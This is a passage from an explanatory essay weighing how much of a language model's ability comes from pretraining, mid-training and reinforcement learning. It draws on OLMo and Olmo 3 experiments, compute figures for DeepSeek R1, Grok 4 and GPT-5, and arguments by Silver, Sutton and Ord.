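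The experiments also show why it is hard to divide credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning fixed and varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. A larger share always led to a better final model. But reinforcement learning added the most, more than 22 points of pass@128 on the hard test, when the share was a moderate 20%. Above that, it added less because the model had already gained more of its ability in pretraining.

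They also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at a fixed compute budget. A combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hard problems. A lot of mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt scores on problems at the edge of competence, while heavy reinforcement learning did best on the hard problems. With larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hard problems, so the best mixture depends on the budget and the measure.

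The main comparison may not be quite equal. Full mid-training is 1 billion tokens and full reinforcement learning is 100 steps, but by Zhang and colleagues' conversion formula, 100 steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens. The larger point about interaction doesn't depend on the two amounts being equal.

The scale is a more serious limit. The models had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and never saw ordinary prose. Their pretraining data consisted of solved problems of the same kind as the test, so it was much more like a very large fine-tuning set than like the web. The results are good evidence about how the training stages depend on each other, but they don't show how much each stage contributes to a frontier model's generality.

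### Where pretraining ends

Real pipelines no longer have a clean boundary between learning from the web and learning to be an assistant. Mid-training can change the training settings as well as the text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 developers steadily reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero during this stage.

This short stage can matter a great deal. *How2Everything* (2026) scores OLMo checkpoints on How2Bench, a test of writing step-by-step procedures.

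| Checkpoint | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | not given |

The 7-billion-parameter model reached 7.10 a fifth of the way through pretraining. The remaining four-fifths added about 3 points, and mid-training added about 12. The model's answers were almost exactly the same length before and after mid-training, so longer answers don't explain the gain. For the smaller model, post-training lowered the score slightly.

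Some of this gain may still come from pretraining. When the OLMo 2 developers pretrained with a higher learning rate, the improvement from mid-training grew by exactly as much as pretraining performance fell. Lowering the learning rate during mid-training seems to help a model consolidate what it learned in pretraining. Comparing checkpoints from before and after mid-training can't separate this effect from the effect of the new text.

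A cleaner comparison changes only the training text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the successor to OLMo 2. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion, under 2% as many. Starting from an earlier checkpoint, they tried several mid-training mixtures of the same total size and averaged the scores over groups of benchmarks.

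| Mid-training text | Math | Code | Science and math, multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, questions and instructions, without math, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 72.5 |
| Math, code and reasoning, without questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 73.1 |

The choice of mixture more than doubled the math score and nearly tripled the code score, while knowledge scores changed by a few points. The training objective in every row was next-token prediction, so a defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could credit these gains to pretraining. A critic could say that training on 100 billion tokens of selected exercises is targeted, just as post-training is.

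Much of the selected text came from other models. Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write out their reasoning on tasks such as debugging a program or working backwards from an answer to the original problem. In small trials, adding this text raised scores by about 14 points on competition mathematics and by 14 and 20 points on two coding tests, compared with a data mixture that was already strong in math and code. A base model learns from o4-mini's solutions by predicting the next token, but some of what it learns exists only because OpenAI trained o4-mini with reinforcement learning.

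This also affects how to interpret the small changes that RLVR makes to recent base models. If a model's mid-training data already included thousands of examples of someone checking a solution and starting again, a few updates may be enough to make the model do this regularly. The same updates might achieve little on a base model trained only on web text.

With the total number of tokens held constant, adding instructions and reasoning to the mixture raised scores across the board. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and math rose from 43.1 to 48.7. But when the instruction data included the special tokens that mark conversation turns, the model began to produce those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, it scored 46.02. The score dropped mostly because the grading program failed to find the answers, so a benchmark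 score can fall sharply after a training stage that barely changed the skill being tested.

Benchmark questions can also leak in at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test sets inside popular mid-training sources and removed them. The leak had raised some scores substantially, but it did not help on GSM8K, where the model trained on the cleaned text did better, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

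Post-training then produced uneven gains. The next table compares the finished 32-billion-parameter base model with Olmo 3.1 Think, the version with the most reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.8 | 96.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 77.6 | 88.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.8 to 84.0, depending on the subject group | 86.4 |

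The two sets of scores come from different test suites, and the post-trained model writes long reasoning before it answers, so small differences mean little. The pattern still fits the division between knowledge and capabilities, because scores on exam questions were already high when next-token training ended, while the math score more than doubled afterwards.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and remove the boundary altogether. In the version of reinforcement learning they use, the model makes N attempts at a problem, and each correct answer gets the weight

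weight = 1 / (share of the N attempts that were correct),

while each wrong answer gets zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each of the 4 has a weight of 4. Training then makes the tokens of those answers more probable, using the same loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning of this kind is next-token prediction on text that the model wrote itself and a checker approved.

On this view, nearly everything in a finished model comes from next-token prediction, but that claim is now almost uninformative. It is more useful to distinguish training text by whether it was written by people, by stronger models, or by the model itself and then accepted by a checker. The superficial alignment hypothesis is mainly a claim about pretraining text, so the use of the same loss in post-training should not count as evidence for it.

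Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of solved puzzles. Some runs kept the stages separate, and others mixed the puzzles into late pretraining and reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the best separate-stage model was more accurate on the main puzzles than any of the mixed ones, but afterwards the best mixed models were ahead. A checkpoint's score is therefore a poor measure of what a training stage contributed, because the stage may mainly help by making later training work better.

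Mixing also preserved general ability better than a separate puzzle stage, which reduced it somewhat. Song and colleagues caution that the experiments were small and most runs used one reinforcement learning task at a time.

### Shares of compute

Compute is one of the few quantities that developers sometimes publish for each training stage. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 5% as much compute as training its base model. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used to price the base model, that is roughly $294,000 against $5.6 million. Neither figure includes the experiments that preceded the final runs.

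Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining, mid-training and an extension for long documents took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and post-training took about 9. The 9 days included a lot of testing and repeated runs with different settings, because the theory of post-training is less developed and the team had to find good settings by trial. To make Olmo 3.1 Think, they continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This used about 4,700 GPU-days, or 12% of the roughly 40,700 used in the first stage of pretraining.

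Frontier developers appear to have gone much further. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch argued that this was because spending more on post-training a smaller model had become a better use of money than a larger pretraining run. OpenAI has not published the figures.

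No frontier laboratory has published a full account of how it trained a current flagship model, which would include the compute for each stage, the contents of the mid-training text, the number and kind of reinforcement learning tasks, and the scores of the intermediate checkpoints. Developers of openly released models often leave out information too. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose developers don't reveal the pretraining or mid-training data, and that Alibaba did not release a base version of Qwen 3 32B, one of their main points of comparison.

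Even a complete account of compute would not show how much of a model's ability came from each stage of training. A small stage can make a large difference, as mid-training did for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate attempts, and with a pass-or-fail reward, a group of attempts that all fail uses as much compute as any other but teaches the model nothing. A laboratory with an inefficient method would therefore report a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning without getting more ability from it.

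Returns also diminish within each stage. In many of the small experiments, the first tenth of the spending on reinforcement learning brings most of the gain. If the same is true at a laboratory that spends equal amounts on pretraining and reinforcement learning, it may gain very little from the last half of its reinforcement learning. Its decision can still be sensible, because another doubling of pretraining might bring less.

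### Positions on the credit

The most common view among model builders is that pretraining supplies breadth and later training makes it usable. OpenAI expressed an early version of this view when it described InstructGPT as "unlocking" GPT-3. Ettinger and colleagues design their base model so that post-training can easily elicit reasoning, tool use and instruction following. The case for this view is strong on breadth, because pretraining covers trillions of tokens on every subject that people write about, while reinforcement learning covers the tasks for which someone has built a checker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, later training did not enable the model to handle a setting that was missing from pretraining.

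The word "usable" is the weak part, because Zhang and colleagues' base model solved almost none of the hard problems in 128 attempts. By Li and Liu's definition, the later gains on those problems look more like creation than elicitation.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond what people already know. They add that the supply of good human text is running out, and they expect the next large gains to come from agents that act, observe the results and learn from them. One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof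 checker.

AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can produce most of its own training data when an exact checker takes little compute to run. It doesn't show that learning from experience could replace learning from human text, since AlphaProof learned from human proofs first. The method also doesn't obviously extend to the breadth of a chatbot, because a program can verify every formal proof but not most advice, translations or history essays.

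The case for learning from experience is stronger in tasks with many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes reinforcement learning as the way to turn planning, tool use and memory from fixed abilities into adaptive behavior. An agent that runs a command sees the actual result, which no web page contains, and it can earn rewards for progress along the way. But this account starts from a model that already has the fixed abilities. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* calls it unclear whether current methods reach the full promise of reinforcement learning, and argues that they would need to deliberately reward a model for trying new things.

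Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on the economics of AI, questions how far reinforcement learning can go. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he separates two of its effects: it makes a model reason better at a given answer length, and it lets the model use much longer answers. He attributes most of the gains to longer answers, which users pay for every time they run the model. He estimates from published charts that reinforcement learning needs about 100 times more compute to match the gain from making answers 10 times longer.

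He also gives a reason why progress looked fast at first. When reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of pretraining's compute, a tenfold increase barely changed the total. Once the two are equal, as xAI's chart suggests they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run use more than five times as much compute.

Longer answers account for some of the gains in small models. In the token-borrowing experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length. Ord's rate of exchange is less certain, because it is based on a few charts from companies that don't publish the underlying data, and because the efficiency of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the choice of problems. Zhang and colleagues got large gains or none from the same number of problems, depending only on how difficult the problems were.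 A laboratory that gets better at choosing problems would therefore have a different rate of exchange.

Ord and the advocates of learning from experience mostly disagree about the future. Both positions are compatible with the view that current models get their breadth from human text and much of their strength in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning.

### Which 2026 results bear on the dispute

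A flagship model's score on a hard benchmark in 2026 is weak evidence of where the ability came from. A higher score than last year's could come from a larger pretraining run, a better mid-training mixture, more reinforcement learning, longer answers or better software around the model, and outsiders can't tell these apart. When a model solves a research problem that no person had solved, it was not simply repeating a published solution. But the result doesn't show whether the base model could have found the solution in a million attempts or whether reinforcement learning taught a method that the base model lacked.

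Comparisons between versions are informative only if the versions share a base model. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think share one, and Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think's additional weeks of reinforcement learning improved performance. They also released models trained directly from the base model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after removing overlaps between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training text. Researchers can use these to study reinforcement learning on a model whose training text is entirely public.

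The 2026 studies that follow open models from one checkpoint to the next, such as *How2Everything* and the task-complexity measurements, are relevant to the dispute for the same reason, but they are limited by the size of the models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its developers ran far less reinforcement learning than xAI reported for Grok 4, so the balance could be different in a frontier model.

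A frontier laboratory could provide better evidence without releasing any weights by publishing pass@k for its checkpoints at the end of pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It would need to test them on the benchmarks it already reports, with the same tools and answer-length limits, and with prompts suited to each checkpoint. The results would show how many of the final model's successes the pretrained checkpoint could already reach within a few hundred attempts.
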